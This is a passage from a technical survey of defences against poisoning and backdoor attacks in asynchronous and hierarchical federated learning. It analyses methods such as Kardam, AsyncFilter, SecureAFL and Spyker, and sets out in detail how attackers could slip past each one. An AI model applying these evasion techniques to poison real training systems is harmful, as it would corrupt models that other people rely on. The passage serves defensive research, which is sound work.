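2. When it has 2f + 1 updates, it sorts them into clusters by the angles between them and keeps the largest cluster. It shortens any update in the cluster that is longer than the median length, then averages the cluster.
3. If an update on a recent older version arrives, the server sends that client the latest model immediately and sets the update aside. At the next step, it clusters the late update together with those it already has for the same old version, and keeps it if it falls in the largest cluster.
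4. It adds the surviving late updates to the new model with a reduced weight.

The weight in step 4 is η · (share of clients that were late) / (number of versions they are behind), where η is the server's learning rate. If three of 40 clients are two versions behind, the weight is 3.75% of η. In the CIFAR-10 tests, where η was 0.25, their average update would have had a weight of less than 1%. (The published formula subtracts this term, which would undo the late clients' progress, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.) Even so, when f was small relative to the number of clients, Catalyst was more accurate than an adapted FLAME that ignored late updates.

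Each client can contribute only one update per model version, so f attackers can supply at most f of the 2f + 1 updates. If 12 attackers all arrive early, they supply 12 of the 25 updates, and the other 13 are honest. This majority is enough if the honest updates form a single cluster. If non-IID data split them into clusters of seven and six, the attackers can form the largest cluster by sending similar updates, and the server will build the next model from theirs.

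Attackers can also send nothing. Cox and colleagues write that Catalyst needs at least 2f + 1 clients, but with exactly that number, one silent client could stop training. The network needs at least 3f + 1 clients for the honest ones to reach 2f + 1 on their own. The paper's pseudocode implies the same minimum.

### What Catalyst's gains measure

Cox and colleagues tested Catalyst with 40 clients, ten of them malicious. The attackers either sent random noise (the perturbation attack) or multiplied their updates by −10 (gradient inversion). The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 and perplexity on WikiText-2, a language-modelling dataset. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the text, so lower is better.

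| Method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, inversion | WikiText-2, no attack | WikiText-2, noise | WikiText-2, inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAsync | 50.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1,507 | 18,335 | no result |
| Kardam | 64.8% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 1,341 | 18,508 | no result |
| BASGD | 42.8% | 55.5% | 39.3% | 1,062 | 1,854 | 1,878 |
| Catalyst | 64.6% | 62.2% | 68.7% | 1,060 | 1,203 | 1,509 |

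The researchers report that Catalyst's accuracy was up to 1.54 times that of earlier asynchronous methods under perturbation and up to 1.75 times under gradient inversion. The 1.75 comes from CIFAR-10, where Catalyst reached 68.7% and BASGD, the strongest competitor, reached 39.3%. The 1.54 matches the ratio of two perplexities, 1,854 and 1,203, so it does not describe accuracy. Under perturbation, Catalyst's accuracy was 1.12 times BASGD's on CIFAR-10 and 1.06 times on MNIST.

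These results come from a fixed point in training, so they reflect both how fast each method trains and how good its final model is. On CIFAR-10 under gradient inversion, the gap remained in longer runs, where Catalyst reached nearly 80% accuracy and BASGD about 40%. On MNIST, a backdoor attack succeeded 0.5% of the time against Catalyst, compared with 12.7% against Kardam and 34.4% against BASGD.

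The columns without an attack do not show how much the defences reduce performance. Cox and colleagues gave BASGD 2f + 1 buffers and set f to zero when there were no attackers, so it had only one buffer and nothing to compare it with. Catalyst waited for only two updates in those runs, but for 21 when there were ten attackers. A real server has to choose f before it knows whether anyone is attacking. The different settings may also explain why BASGD did better on CIFAR-10 with noisy attackers than with none.

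In another test, on MNIST with 60 clients, Catalyst's accuracy hardly changed as the share of attackers rose to about 45%. At that share, however, with 27 attackers, the server has to wait for 55 of the 60 clients, which is close to synchronous training. The tests also did not include attackers who were faster than everyone else, although the design allows for them, because training times averaged 100 seconds with a standard deviation of 20 for both honest and malicious clients.

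### Comparing updates of the same age

AsyncFilter, which Kang and Li of the University of Toronto presented at the Middleware conference in 2024, does not need many updates on one version. In most of their tests, the server waited for any 40 of 100 clients and then compared each update with others of equal staleness. Kang and Li had observed that updates of equal staleness gather around a common centre, and that uneven data spread them out around it. Even with IID data, the differences between staleness levels were larger than those between honest and poisoned updates. The filter has four steps:

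1. The server groups the updates by staleness.
2. It maintains a running average for each group from round to round, so that even a lone update has something to be compared with.
3. It gives each update a score: the distance to its own group's average, divided by the square root of the sum of its squared distances to all the groups' averages.
4. It sorts the scores into three clusters. It rejects the updates in the highest cluster, accepts those in the lowest, and lets the middle ones contribute later.

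The middle cluster is meant to protect honest clients with unusual data. When Kang and Li used only two clusters, the filter rejected too many honest updates, and accuracy was lower under all four attacks they tested.

An update that lies 2 from its own group's average and 3 and 6 from two others scores 2/√(4 + 9 + 36) = 0.29. If it instead lay 6 from its own group's average and 2 and 3 from the others, it would score 0.86. An update that is 1,000 away from all three averages scores only 0.58, because the division cancels out its size. As published, the formula therefore measures how well an update fits its own age group more than how extreme it is, so an honest update that happens to resemble another group can score worse than a huge malicious one.

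Grouping by age also puts the fast attackers together. In the example based on PoiSAFL, the freshest group contains 12 attackers and 8 honest clients. If the honest updates are all 0 and the poisoned ones are all 1, that round's average is 0.6, which is closer to the poisoned updates. The filter adds new updates to the running average before it rejects any, so a few such rounds would make the honest clients look more suspicious than the attackers.

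Kang and Li compared AsyncFilter with undefended FedBuff. The four attacks were gradient deviation, which pushes the model against its normal direction; "A Little Is Enough"; and Min-Max and Min-Sum, which keep poisoned updates about as close to the honest ones as those are to one another. Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was as follows, with FedBuff first and AsyncFilter second:

| Attack | 20 attackers, uneven data | 20 attackers, extremely uneven data | 40 attackers, uneven data |
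|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient deviation | 72.2% / 79.1% | 10.0% / 30.7% | 10.0% / 31.3% |
| A Little Is Enough | 86.2% / 83.1% | 63.4% / 60.4% | 85.3% / 83.1% |
| Min-Max | 77.4% / 81.0% | 31.8% / 41.6% | 72.7% / 78.9% |
| Min-Sum | 65.9% / 86.1% | 73.7% / 69.0% | 73.1% / 85.0% |

AsyncFilter helped most against the most damaging attacks, but under gradient deviation the model still reached only about 31% accuracy in the two harder settings. The filter did slightly more harm than the "A Little Is Enough" attack in all three settings, and slightly more than Min-Sum when the data was extremely uneven. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since FedBuff did better against 40 Min-Sum attackers than against 20.

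The abstract gives maximum gains of 7%, 20%, 16% and 39% on four datasets, but these are not all in the same units. The 16% for CIFAR-10 matches the relative improvement from 52.0% to 60.2%, a gain of about eight percentage points. The 39% for CINIC-10, a larger dataset of the same kind, is in percentage points. Without attackers, AsyncFilter's accuracy ranged from 0.9 percentage points above FedBuff's to 2.6 below it.

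Kang and Li also prove that an honest client's expected score is lower than an attacker's. The proof covers attackers who simply reverse their updates, and it assumes that honest gradients do not differ too much from their mean, which can be false when the data is very uneven.

### Repairing a model after an attack

A filter may need several rounds to identify an attacker, and by then poisoned updates have already affected the model. FedHAN, by Wang et al., removes the attackers and then repairs the model. In a preliminary test, this gave better accuracy than only removing the attackers.

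FedHAN's server stores the latest update from every client and changes the global model after K new ones have arrived. Weaker devices can train a smaller version of the model, and the server fills in their missing parameters from earlier updates. To allow for staleness, the server measures the distance between each client's update and the global update from the round in which that client's model originated. It then uses DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that does not need the number of clusters in advance, to check whether these distances form a single group. If they do, the server rejects no clients. If there are several groups or any outliers, it splits the clients into two groups and removes the group with the larger distances.

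Unlike AsyncFilter, FedHAN can therefore leave a clean network alone. However, a single honest client with unusual data can be enough of an outlier to trigger a removal, and each removal starts the repair procedure:

1. The server goes back m rounds, to a model it presumes to be clean.
2. It repeats the training from there without the removed clients. In the first few rounds, and at regular intervals afterwards, the remaining clients compute new updates.
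3. In the other rounds, the server estimates what each client would have sent, using the client's stored update and the difference between the repaired model ŵ and the original model w:

estimated update = stored update + H · (ŵ − w)

H describes how the gradient changes as the model moves. The server approximates it from recent changes in the models and updates, using a standard method called L-BFGS. In the earlier one-parameter example, the loss was (w − 3)², so the gradient was 2(w − 3) and H was 2. Suppose an attack had pushed the model to w = 5, where an honest client sent a gradient of 4. If the repaired model is at w = 2, the estimate is 4 + 2 · (2 − 5) = −2, which is exactly the gradient the client would compute there. For a neural network, H varies with the model's parameters, so the estimates get worse as the two models move apart. The periodic new updates are meant to correct this.

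If the server goes back 50 rounds and asks for new updates in the first ten and in every tenth round after that, each client has to train only 14 times. But the server has to store about mK + 4N model-sized records for N clients, according to Wang et al.'s formula. With m = 50, K = 20 and N = 1,000, that is 5,000 records, or 200 gigabytes for a model with 10 million parameters at four bytes each.

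Wang et al. tested detection with 50 clients, ten of them malicious. FedHAN classified every client correctly under an attack designed to evade the trimmed mean. Its accuracy was 87–91% for backdoors and 82–90% for label flipping, depending on the dataset. The paper's table and text give opposite labels to the false positive and false negative rates. The text's labels fit the overall accuracy much better, given that four fifths of the clients were honest. By those labels, FedHAN missed 31% of the label-flipping attackers on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 14% of the honest clients.

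These errors also affect the repair, because attackers the server missed take part in the repeated training. In tests with 5, 10 or 20 attackers, Wang et al. ran detection in round 50 and compared the repaired models in round 60. They report that FedHAN's models were about 7% more accurate than those of other recovery methods, and that the backdoor success rate fell to about 12.7%. They compared FedHAN's detection only with that of FoolsGold and FLDetector, not with that of BASGD, Catalyst or AsyncFilter.

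Fast attackers could defeat the detection step. The recovery tests used K = 20 and up to 20 malicious clients, so if all 20 attackers uploaded before anyone else, they would supply every new update in that round. FedHAN then adds stored updates from other clients, but only those that point in a similar direction, which would exclude most honest ones. It judges clients against the resulting global update, and the honest clients would be far from it. The repair also needs to start from a clean model, but if the attack began more than m rounds before the server detected it, that model is already poisoned.

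## Judging each update by past behaviour

A server can check each update by comparing it with earlier ones, without trusted data or waiting for a full buffer. Honest gradients change gradually as the model trains, so a sudden jump suggests an attack. Kardam (2018) and SecureAFL (2026) both use this idea to handle updates as they arrive. However, the comparison only tests consistency, so a client that is malicious in a consistent way can pass.

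### Kardam's filters

Kardam, Damaskinos and colleagues' defence, measures how fast gradients change compared with the model. When client p sends a gradient g_p, the server compares it with g_q, the last gradient it applied:

‖g_p − g_q‖ / ‖x_t − x_(t−1)‖

The ratio's denominator is the distance the model moved in the last step. Each client also has its own ratio, calculated from its last two gradients and the models it computed them on. The server accepts the new gradient if its ratio is no higher than the (n − f)th smallest of the clients' ratios, where n is the number of clients and f is the assumed number of attackers. With ten clients and f = 3, the limit is the seventh smallest ratio.

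In the earlier one-parameter example, where the loss was (w − 3)², suppose the server has just applied a gradient of −3 and moved the model from 1.5 to 2.25. An honest client that trains on the new model sends −1.5. The ratio is 1.5/0.75 = 2, the same as for every other honest client, so the server accepts the gradient. An attacker who reverses this gradient and multiplies it by ten sends 15, which has a ratio of 18/0.75 = 24, and the server rejects it.

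A gradient that passes this test goes through the frequency filter, which stops a few clients from supplying most of the accepted gradients. Finally, the server multiplies stale gradients by a damping factor that falls with staleness τ, such as e^(−0.2τ). This factor is 0.37 at a staleness of 5 and 0.02 at 20. In a test on CIFAR-100 with an average staleness of 12, training without damping diverged. The exponential factor worked better there than the more common 1/(1 + τ), but worse when staleness was much higher, because it reduced the oldest gradients to almost nothing.

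Damaskinos and colleagues prove that Kardam converges if n > 3f + 1, so attackers must make up less than a third of the clients. Xie and colleagues point out that this is much stricter than the usual requirement of an honest majority.

### Conflicting tests of Kardam

Damaskinos and colleagues report that Kardam rejected every malicious gradient when three of ten clients reversed their gradients and multiplied them by ten. Yang and Li used the same attack in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, with three malicious clients out of 30. With f set to 3, the true number of malicious clients, Kardam rejected 51.1% of honest gradients and 51.1% of malicious ones, and training failed. The ratio test alone rejected 41% of the honest gradients and 40% of the malicious ones.

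Yang and Li trained a larger network than Damaskinos and colleagues did, with an initial learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.0015. They also computed each gradient on 25 examples instead of 100, which makes honest gradients noisier. Their counts cover a whole run that never converged, so they may mostly reflect how the filter behaves once the model is ruined. Even so, the counts show that the 2018 result does not hold in general.

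The filter also rejects honest gradients when nobody is attacking. With f = 3 and ten honest clients, Damaskinos and colleagues found that it dropped 20% to 28% of gradients, depending on the damping factor. They expect it to reject gradients from the fastest clients, which reach sharply curved parts of the loss before the others, and from the slowest, which are still there after the others have left.

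### Why a smooth attacker passes

Kardam sets an upper limit on the ratio but no lower one, so the ratio test can accept an attacker's repeated gradient and reject an honest client's new one. In the example, an attacker could send −3 again after the server has moved to 2.25. The ratio is zero, so the gradient passes and moves the model to 3, the minimum. An honest client would now send 0, which differs from −3 by 3, so its ratio is 3/0.75 = 4 and the server rejects it. If a second attacker repeats −3, the model moves past the minimum to 3.75. The frequency filter limits how long the attackers can continue.

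Damaskinos and colleagues describe a related attack, in which malicious clients send gradients that have tiny ratios and barely change the model. These gradients fill places below the limit, so the filter rejects f honest clients instead. With ten clients and three attackers, only four of the seven honest clients would still contribute.

*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) has clients apply the same test to the models they receive from servers. A malicious server can pass this test with a well-crafted model that is arbitrarily far from the correct ones, so the paper's system, LiuBei, adds a second filter that limits the distance between successive models.

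### Shrinking repeat uploads

Kardam's frequency filter rejects clients that upload too often. A newer method, Throttle, accepts their updates but gives each further update less weight. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues designed it to counter flooding attacks, in which a malicious client overwhelms the server with updates (*Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, 2026). They object that Dahan and Levy's guarantee assumes the malicious share of updates stays below a limit, which a flooding attacker can exceed.

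With n clients, Throttle gives each client's first update in a round a weight of 1/n, its second 1/q, its third 1/q² and so on. However often a client uploads, its total weight stays below 1/n + 1/(q − 1). With ten clients and q = 11, the limit is 0.2, twice the weight of a client that uploads once. With q = 2, it is 1.1, or 11 times as much, so q has to be large when there are many clients. As q grows, Throttle approaches synchronous training.

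The server also clips each client's first update of the round to limit its distance from an average of the previous round's first updates, and it shortens later updates that exceed a maximum length. Once every client has reported, the server discards all unfinished work and restarts every client from the same model.

Otsuka and colleagues found that Throttle was faster and more robust than the other methods they tested, and better than ordinary asynchronous training even without attackers. Their analysis assumes that all clients draw from the same data. The algorithm also depends on every client taking part. If one client never uploads, the round does not end, and the weights of the others' repeat updates shrink towards zero until the model stops changing.

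### The ratio in SecureAFL

SecureAFL, by Gao and colleagues, compares each client with its own past instead of with the last gradient from any client. When an update arrives, the server calculates

λ = ‖change in the client's update‖ / ‖change in the model‖

Both changes are measured since the client's previous upload, and "the model" means the version of the global model that the client trained on. Suppose a client trained first on the model (1, 1) and then on (1.3, 1.4). The model changed by (0.3, 0.4), which has a length of 0.5. The ratio depends on what the client sent each time:

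| Client's behaviour | Previous update | New update | Length of change | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (2, −1) | (1.4, −0.2) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Starts reversing its updates | (2, −1) | (−1.4, 0.2) | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Reverses both updates | (−2, 1) | (−1.4, 0.2) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Reverses both and multiplies by ten | (−20, 10) | (−14, 2) | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Repeats one harmful update | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 0 | 0 |

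The server adds λ to a list of all the ratios so far and accepts the update if λ is no higher than a chosen percentile of the list, which Gao and colleagues set at the 80th. If the ratio at that percentile is 3, the server rejects the client that starts reversing its updates and the one that enlarges them. It accepts the two that reverse or repeat updates of normal size from the beginning.

An honest client with rare data is more likely to pass this test than AFLGuard's, because its updates need to resemble only its own earlier ones. However, a fast honest client may fail it. If the model has moved by only 0.01 since the client's last upload, and random sampling of its data has changed its gradient by 0.1, the ratio of gradient change to model change is at least about 10 even if nothing is wrong.

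The server can use the percentile without knowing the number of attackers, but attackers can influence its value. Every upload adds an entry to the list, so fast clients contribute more entries. Suppose attackers send 38% of the updates, the share estimated earlier for PoiSAFL. If their ratios are all higher than the honest ones, the 80th percentile is itself a malicious ratio, and almost half of the malicious updates pass. If their ratios are all close to zero, the limit falls and the server rejects about a third of honest updates, instead of a fifth.

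### Estimating the absent clients

After checking the update, the server estimates what every other client would send if it trained on the current model. It does this by correcting each client's last upload for how far the model has moved since then, as in FedHAN's repairs.

The correction depends on how the client's gradient changes when the model moves. For a network with 140,000 parameters, a full table of these effects would have almost 20 billion entries. L-BFGS avoids building this table by storing a few recent movements of the model and the accompanying changes in the client's update. If a movement of 0.5 in some direction changed the update by 1, a further movement of 0.2 in that direction should change it by about 0.4. For directions without such a record, the method uses a rough overall rate of change.

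Gao and colleagues keep records from three rounds. When a client was absent in those rounds, they calculate the changes in its update from the server's estimates. With 50 clients and one upload per round, a given client has only about a 6% chance of having uploaded in the last three rounds, so most records contain no recent information from the client.

The estimates are therefore rough. On Fashion-MNIST, the error averaged 81% of the true update's length in rounds 200 to 300, and fell to 59% after round 700. Always estimating zero would give an error of 100%. With an error of 59%, the estimate is at most 36 degrees from the true direction, so it is usually a useful guide to where the client would move the model.

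### What enters the median

The server then takes the coordinate-wise median of the received update and all the estimates, or of the estimates alone if it rejected the received update. It uses this median to update the model.

Each client contributes one value to this median, however often it uploads. In PoiSAFL's setting, the 12 fast attackers among 60 clients would supply 20% of the values, instead of 38% of a buffer or half of its weight. But the server's estimate for a malicious client is based on that client's past malicious updates, so SecureAFL keeps attackers' influence in the median even when they aren't uploading. Attackers can increase the harm by staying consistent.

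A rejected update could also return through the estimates. Gao and colleagues describe each estimate as starting from the client's most recent upload, and they make no exception for uploads that failed the test. The server would then exclude a poisoned update when it arrives but use a corrected copy of it in the next round.

The table shows error rates from a test of each part's importance on Fashion-MNIST, with 20% of the clients malicious. For the scaling backdoor, which enlarges poisoned updates, it also shows the attack success rate after the slash. The Min-Max attack keeps poisoned updates close to the honest ones.

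| Version | No attack | Sign reversal | Scaling backdoor | Min-Max | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SecureAFL | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Average instead of median | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.40 / 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Filter without estimates | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.72 / 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Estimates and median without filter | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.34 / 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Estimates alone, ignoring the new update | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.57 / 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

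The filter and the median withstood the adaptive attack only when used together. Adding the filter helped a lot, which would be surprising if rejected updates came back a round later, so the program that Gao and colleagues tested may leave those updates out.

The result for sign reversal is also unexpected. The filter without estimates kept the error at 0.20, compared with 0.41 for undefended training, even though steady reversal does not change λ. This may be because the model fits the attackers' own data less well than the honest clients', which would make the attackers' gradients larger and more variable.

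### An error that does not vanish

Gao and colleagues' theorem requires fewer than (n − 1)/2 malicious clients, or at most 24 of 50. It measures progress by the gradient of F, the average loss of the honest clients, because this gradient is zero at a minimum. With a small enough learning rate η, the average squared length of the gradient over T updates is at most

4(F(w₀) − F*) / (ηT) + 4E²

where w₀ is the starting model and F* is the lowest possible loss. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second remains. Its size is limited by

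E² ≤ C · (ζ² + ε² + σ² + L²η²τ²G²)

The four terms in the brackets represent the differences between honest clients' data (ζ), the error in the estimates (ε), the noise in a received gradient (σ), and delay. The delay term grows with the square of the maximum staleness τ, but a smaller learning rate reduces it. L is an upper bound on how sharply the loss curves, and C is a constant that depends on the share of attackers.

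This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because the theorem assumes limits on the two things that are hardest to control. The first is the error of the estimates, which Gao and colleagues measured but did not derive a limit for. The second is G, the typical length of any vector in the median, including malicious ones. They attribute the limit on G to the filter or to clipping, but SecureAFL clips only the first update of the whole run, and the filter restricts how fast an update changes, not how long it is, so a patient attacker could lengthen its updates a little each time.

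### The work for each arrival

When an update arrives, plain asynchronous training makes one change to the model, which takes little computation. SecureAFL has to calculate n − 1 estimates and then find a median of up to n values for every parameter. In tests on Fashion-MNIST with a network of 140,000 parameters, SecureAFL still took just 0.03 seconds for 50 clients and 0.06 for 300, compared with 0.02 and 0.04 for plain training. AFLGuard was slightly slower than SecureAFL.

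These networks were small. With a million clients and a model of 10 million parameters, the server would have to process 10 trillion numbers for each arriving update.

Storage grows in the same way. For each client, the server keeps the last update and three records of change. This takes about four times as much storage as ACE, which keeps only the last update. For the 10-million-parameter model, this is 9.6 gigabytes for 60 clients and 160 terabytes for a million, excluding old global models. Gao and colleagues' test needed 0.456 gigabytes. SecureAFL is therefore better suited to a few dozen hospitals or companies than to a large population of phones.

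The estimates also reveal more about each client because they show how its training objective changes over time. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding noise or secure aggregation. Noise would make the ratios and estimates less accurate, and secure aggregation would hide the individual updates the server uses to calculate them.

### Eight methods on CIFAR-10

Gao and colleagues compared SecureAFL with undefended training and five earlier defences, using 50 clients with uneven data, ten of them malicious. They tested AsyncDefender, a 2025 defence, separately on the same datasets. It gives more weight to updates with a higher cosine similarity to the global model. On CIFAR-10, the error rates were as follows, with the attack success rate for the backdoor in its own column:

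| Method | No attack | Sign reversal | Random noise | Scaling backdoor: error | Scaling backdoor: success | Min-Max | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Kardam | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| BASGD | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Sageflow | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
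| Zeno++ | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| AFLGuard | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| AsyncDefender | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| SecureAFL | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

SecureAFL's clearest advantage was against the backdoor, which succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 26% for AFLGuard and 54% for Zeno++. Under the adaptive attack, Zeno++ had a slightly lower error than SecureAFL (0.32 against 0.35), but the difference may be due to chance, because the standard deviations over five runs were as high as 0.03. The attacker also designed this attack with knowledge of SecureAFL, which put SecureAFL at a disadvantage.

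AsyncDefender's results fit Gao and colleagues' criticism that an attacker can craft harmful updates that align well with the global model. For example, an update with a component of length 3 in the expected direction and a harmful component of length 1 at a right angle to it still has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the expected direction. Even without an attack, AsyncDefender had an error of 0.24 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.12 for undefended training.

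Sageflow did much worse here than in its original tests. Part of the reason may be that it divides weight among models that arrive in the same interval. If the server handles one model at a time, a poisoned model that passes the entropy filter receives all of that weight.

SecureAFL also had the lowest error on Fashion-MNIST when the share of malicious clients rose to 40%, and it remained stable when the maximum delay rose from 10 to 50 versions. In all these tests, though, each client was equally likely to upload next, so attackers had no advantage from being faster. The tests also left out PoiSAFL, an attack that Gao and colleagues mistakenly list as a defence. PoiSAFL pushes in a similar direction every round and stays within the normal range of distances, so it may also keep its ratio low.

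### Why AFLGuard's error changed

AFLGuard's error of 0.35 under the adaptive attack on Fashion-MNIST is far above the 0.07 that Fang and colleagues reported on MNIST. The easier dataset accounts for only half of the gap, because their own figure for Fashion-MNIST was 0.21. Rivalry is an unlikely explanation for the rest, because Fang is also an author of the SecureAFL paper. The two Fashion-MNIST tests differed as follows:

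| | Fang and colleagues, 2022 | Gao and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clients (malicious) | 100 (20) | 50 (10) |
| Learning rate | 1/3,200 | 1/100 |
| Updates to the model | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| Trusted images | 100, half from one class | 100, drawn evenly from all clients' data |
| Target of the adaptive attack | AFLGuard | SecureAFL |
| AFLGuard's error, no attack | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| AFLGuard's error, adaptive attack | 0.21 | 0.35 |

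The learning rate is a more likely cause of the higher error in 2026 than the changes to the trusted images and the attack's target, which should both have helped AFLGuard. The rate was 32 times as high, so the model moved much farther between versions, which makes a stale client update or server reference more misleading. Even without an attack, AFLGuard was 10 points worse than undefended training, which suggests that it was rejecting many honest updates.

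The width of its acceptance circle could also matter. Fang and colleagues tuned this width on 200 additional clean examples, but Gao and colleagues do not mention doing so.

On CIFAR-10, AFLGuard's error under the adaptive attack was almost the same in both papers, 0.36 and 0.37, while Zeno++'s fell from 0.82 to 0.32. Better-balanced trusted data may have helped Zeno++, which is sensitive to imbalance. Because results can change this much, the ranking of two defences in one paper is weak evidence of how they would rank under other settings.

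### Feature fingerprints

In *Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting*, Shen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that differences in data and devices undermine both comparisons between models' parameters and checks for consistency over time. Their defence, Belisa, instead compares features, which are the internal representations a network forms of its inputs. The server trains a reference model on public data and uses it to measure how the features of the clients' models differ. It then clusters the models by these differences, called feature fingerprints, and removes the malicious ones.

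Public data are easier to obtain than a trusted dataset that matches the clients' private data. But a defence that compares features can still fail. FLARE also compares how models represent data, and simple label flipping seriously damaged it in Pang and colleagues' tests.

In tests on six datasets under five attacks, Belisa's average error was 0.42 times that of the methods it was compared with. Its aggregation was also 12.3 times as fast on average.

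However, an average over competitors can hide a strong one. By the same measure, SecureAFL's error under the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 was 0.51 times the average error of undefended training and the five earlier defences, but Zeno++ had a lower error than SecureAFL.

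## Networks that are both hierarchical and asynchronous

The asynchronous defences in the previous sections check updates that come straight from clients. In a network that also has edge servers, the cloud server receives averages of many clients' updates, and some edge servers may report far more often than others. An attacker can gain influence by sending updates faster at either layer, and some comparisons that hierarchical defences depend on become impossible.

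### Which layer waits

A designer can remove the waiting from the cloud, from the edge, or from both.

If only the edge servers wait, each one collects its clients' models, combines them and sends the result straight to the cloud server. *Secure and Efficient Federated Learning Through Layering and Sharding Blockchain* (2021) describes such a system, which trains synchronously within each group of devices and merges the groups' models asynchronously. In *TrustHFL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues group clients of similar speed so that none waits long. Their system reached a given accuracy in about 66% less time, on average, than the methods they compared it with.

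A network can also be asynchronous between clients and servers but synchronous among the servers. In Sync-Spyker, a variant of the Spyker system described below, each server processes each client's update as soon as it arrives, but the servers periodically stop to exchange models, and each waits until it has all the others' models.

In a fully asynchronous system, neither layer waits. *Asynchronous Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2022), an early proposal, warns that this complexity can make learning unstable, and uses staleness weights to reduce the problem. *Async-HFL* (Yu, Cherkasova and colleagues, 2023) is a three-layer system for sensor networks. Its edge servers, called gateways, choose which devices should train, preferring fast ones with varied gradients. The cloud server periodically moves devices between gateways. In simulations, the system trained 1.08 to 1.31 times as fast as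 earlier asynchronous methods. Yu and colleagues call it robust, but they mean robust to slow or failing devices, not to attackers.

The label "asynchronous" is not always reliable. *Hierarchical Asynchronous Federated Learning Algorithm for Edge Computing Networks* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes edge servers that wait for all participants before combining models.

| Design | Who gains influence by uploading faster | Where a server has several fresh updates to compare |
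|---|---|---|
| Edge waits, cloud does not | edge servers | at each edge server |
| Cloud waits, edge does not | clients, within their own group | at the cloud server |
| Neither waits | both | nowhere, unless a server buffers updates |

### Servers that update one another in Spyker

Spyker, by Zuo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Multi-Server Federated Learning for Geo-Distributed Clients*, has no cloud server. Each client reports to the nearest of several servers, and the servers send one another their models from time to time. Every server keeps an age A for its model, which grows as it processes updates. When server i receives server j's model, it immediately moves its own model towards it:

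wᵢ ← wᵢ + 0.6 · s · (wⱼ − wᵢ), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5(Aⱼ − Aᵢ)/Aᵢ))

If the two models are equally old, s is 0.5 and server i moves 30% of the way. If the other model is twice as old, server i moves 49% of the way, and it can move at most 60%.

With emulated delays between Hong Kong, Paris, Sydney and California, Spyker reached 90% accuracy on MNIST in 22 seconds, while FedAsync with a single server took 59 seconds. The paper lists "Byzantine Learning" among its keywords, but neither the design nor the tests include a malicious participant. Two of the Spyker researchers, Cox and Chen, also worked on Catalyst, a defence for a single server.

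The published rules suggest several weaknesses. A malicious server could claim an enormous age for its model and pull every other server's model 60% of the way towards it. It could also gain influence by sending its model last. If a server receives three models of equal age one after another, the first ends up with 15% of the weight and the last with 30%. A malicious server could also end all further exchanges by never sending its model, because only the server that holds a circulating token can start an exchange, and it passes the token on only after every other server has sent its model.

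Fast clients are also a problem because they send more updates. In Zuo and colleagues' tests, a typical client sent about 300 updates, but a group of fast ones sent around 1,400. Spyker counters this by assigning a lower learning rate to clients that upload more than average. Each client applies the rate itself, so a malicious client can ignore it.

### Five edge servers, one of them captured

Suppose a cloud server acts on each report from five edge servers, and an attacker has captured one of them and makes it report three times as often as the others. In the time that each honest server reports once, the cloud server receives seven reports. Three of these, or 43%, come from the captured server, although it is only one server in five.

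Weighting by staleness makes this worse. In Yu and colleagues' system, the cloud server combines an arriving model with the current one as follows:

new model = (1 − α · s) · current model + α · s · arriving model

where α is a constant and s depends on the arriving model's staleness. Suppose s is the inverse of staleness, counted from 1 for a model with no delay. Between two reports from an honest server, the other servers send six, so its staleness is 7 and its weight 1/7. The four honest servers together get 4/7. The captured server's three reports have only the four honest reports between them. If it spaces its reports evenly, their staleness is 2, 2 and 3, and their weights add up to 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 4/3. Its share is then (4/3) / (4/3 + 4/7), or 70%.

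The captured server can increase its influence further by sending its three reports in a row, because two of them then have a staleness of 1 and get full weight.

| How the cloud server treats reports | Captured server's share |
|---|---|
| Waits for all five servers | 20% |
| Counts every report equally | 43% |
| Inverse staleness, reports evenly spaced | 70% |
| Inverse staleness, reports in a row | 79% |

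These are long-run shares for a small α. When α is large, each report overwrites much of what came before it, so the order of arrival matters more.

An attacker can also slow the honest servers down. If edge servers wait for all their clients, one deliberately slow client in each of the four honest groups could halve those groups' reporting rate. Without staleness weights, the captured server's share of the influence would rise from 3/7 to 3/5, or from 1/5 to 1/3 if it reported at the normal rate. TrustHFL's groups use a timeout, which limits such delays.

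The cloud server can restrict fast edge servers more easily than fast clients, because there are few edge servers and it can identify each one. Accepting one report from each server per cycle returns the captured server's share to 20%, but also limits fast honest regions. Throttle's shrinking weights, with q = 11, would reduce the captured server's share to 27%. Kardam's frequency filter, set for one malicious server, would cap it at a third.

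### Tests with malicious clients

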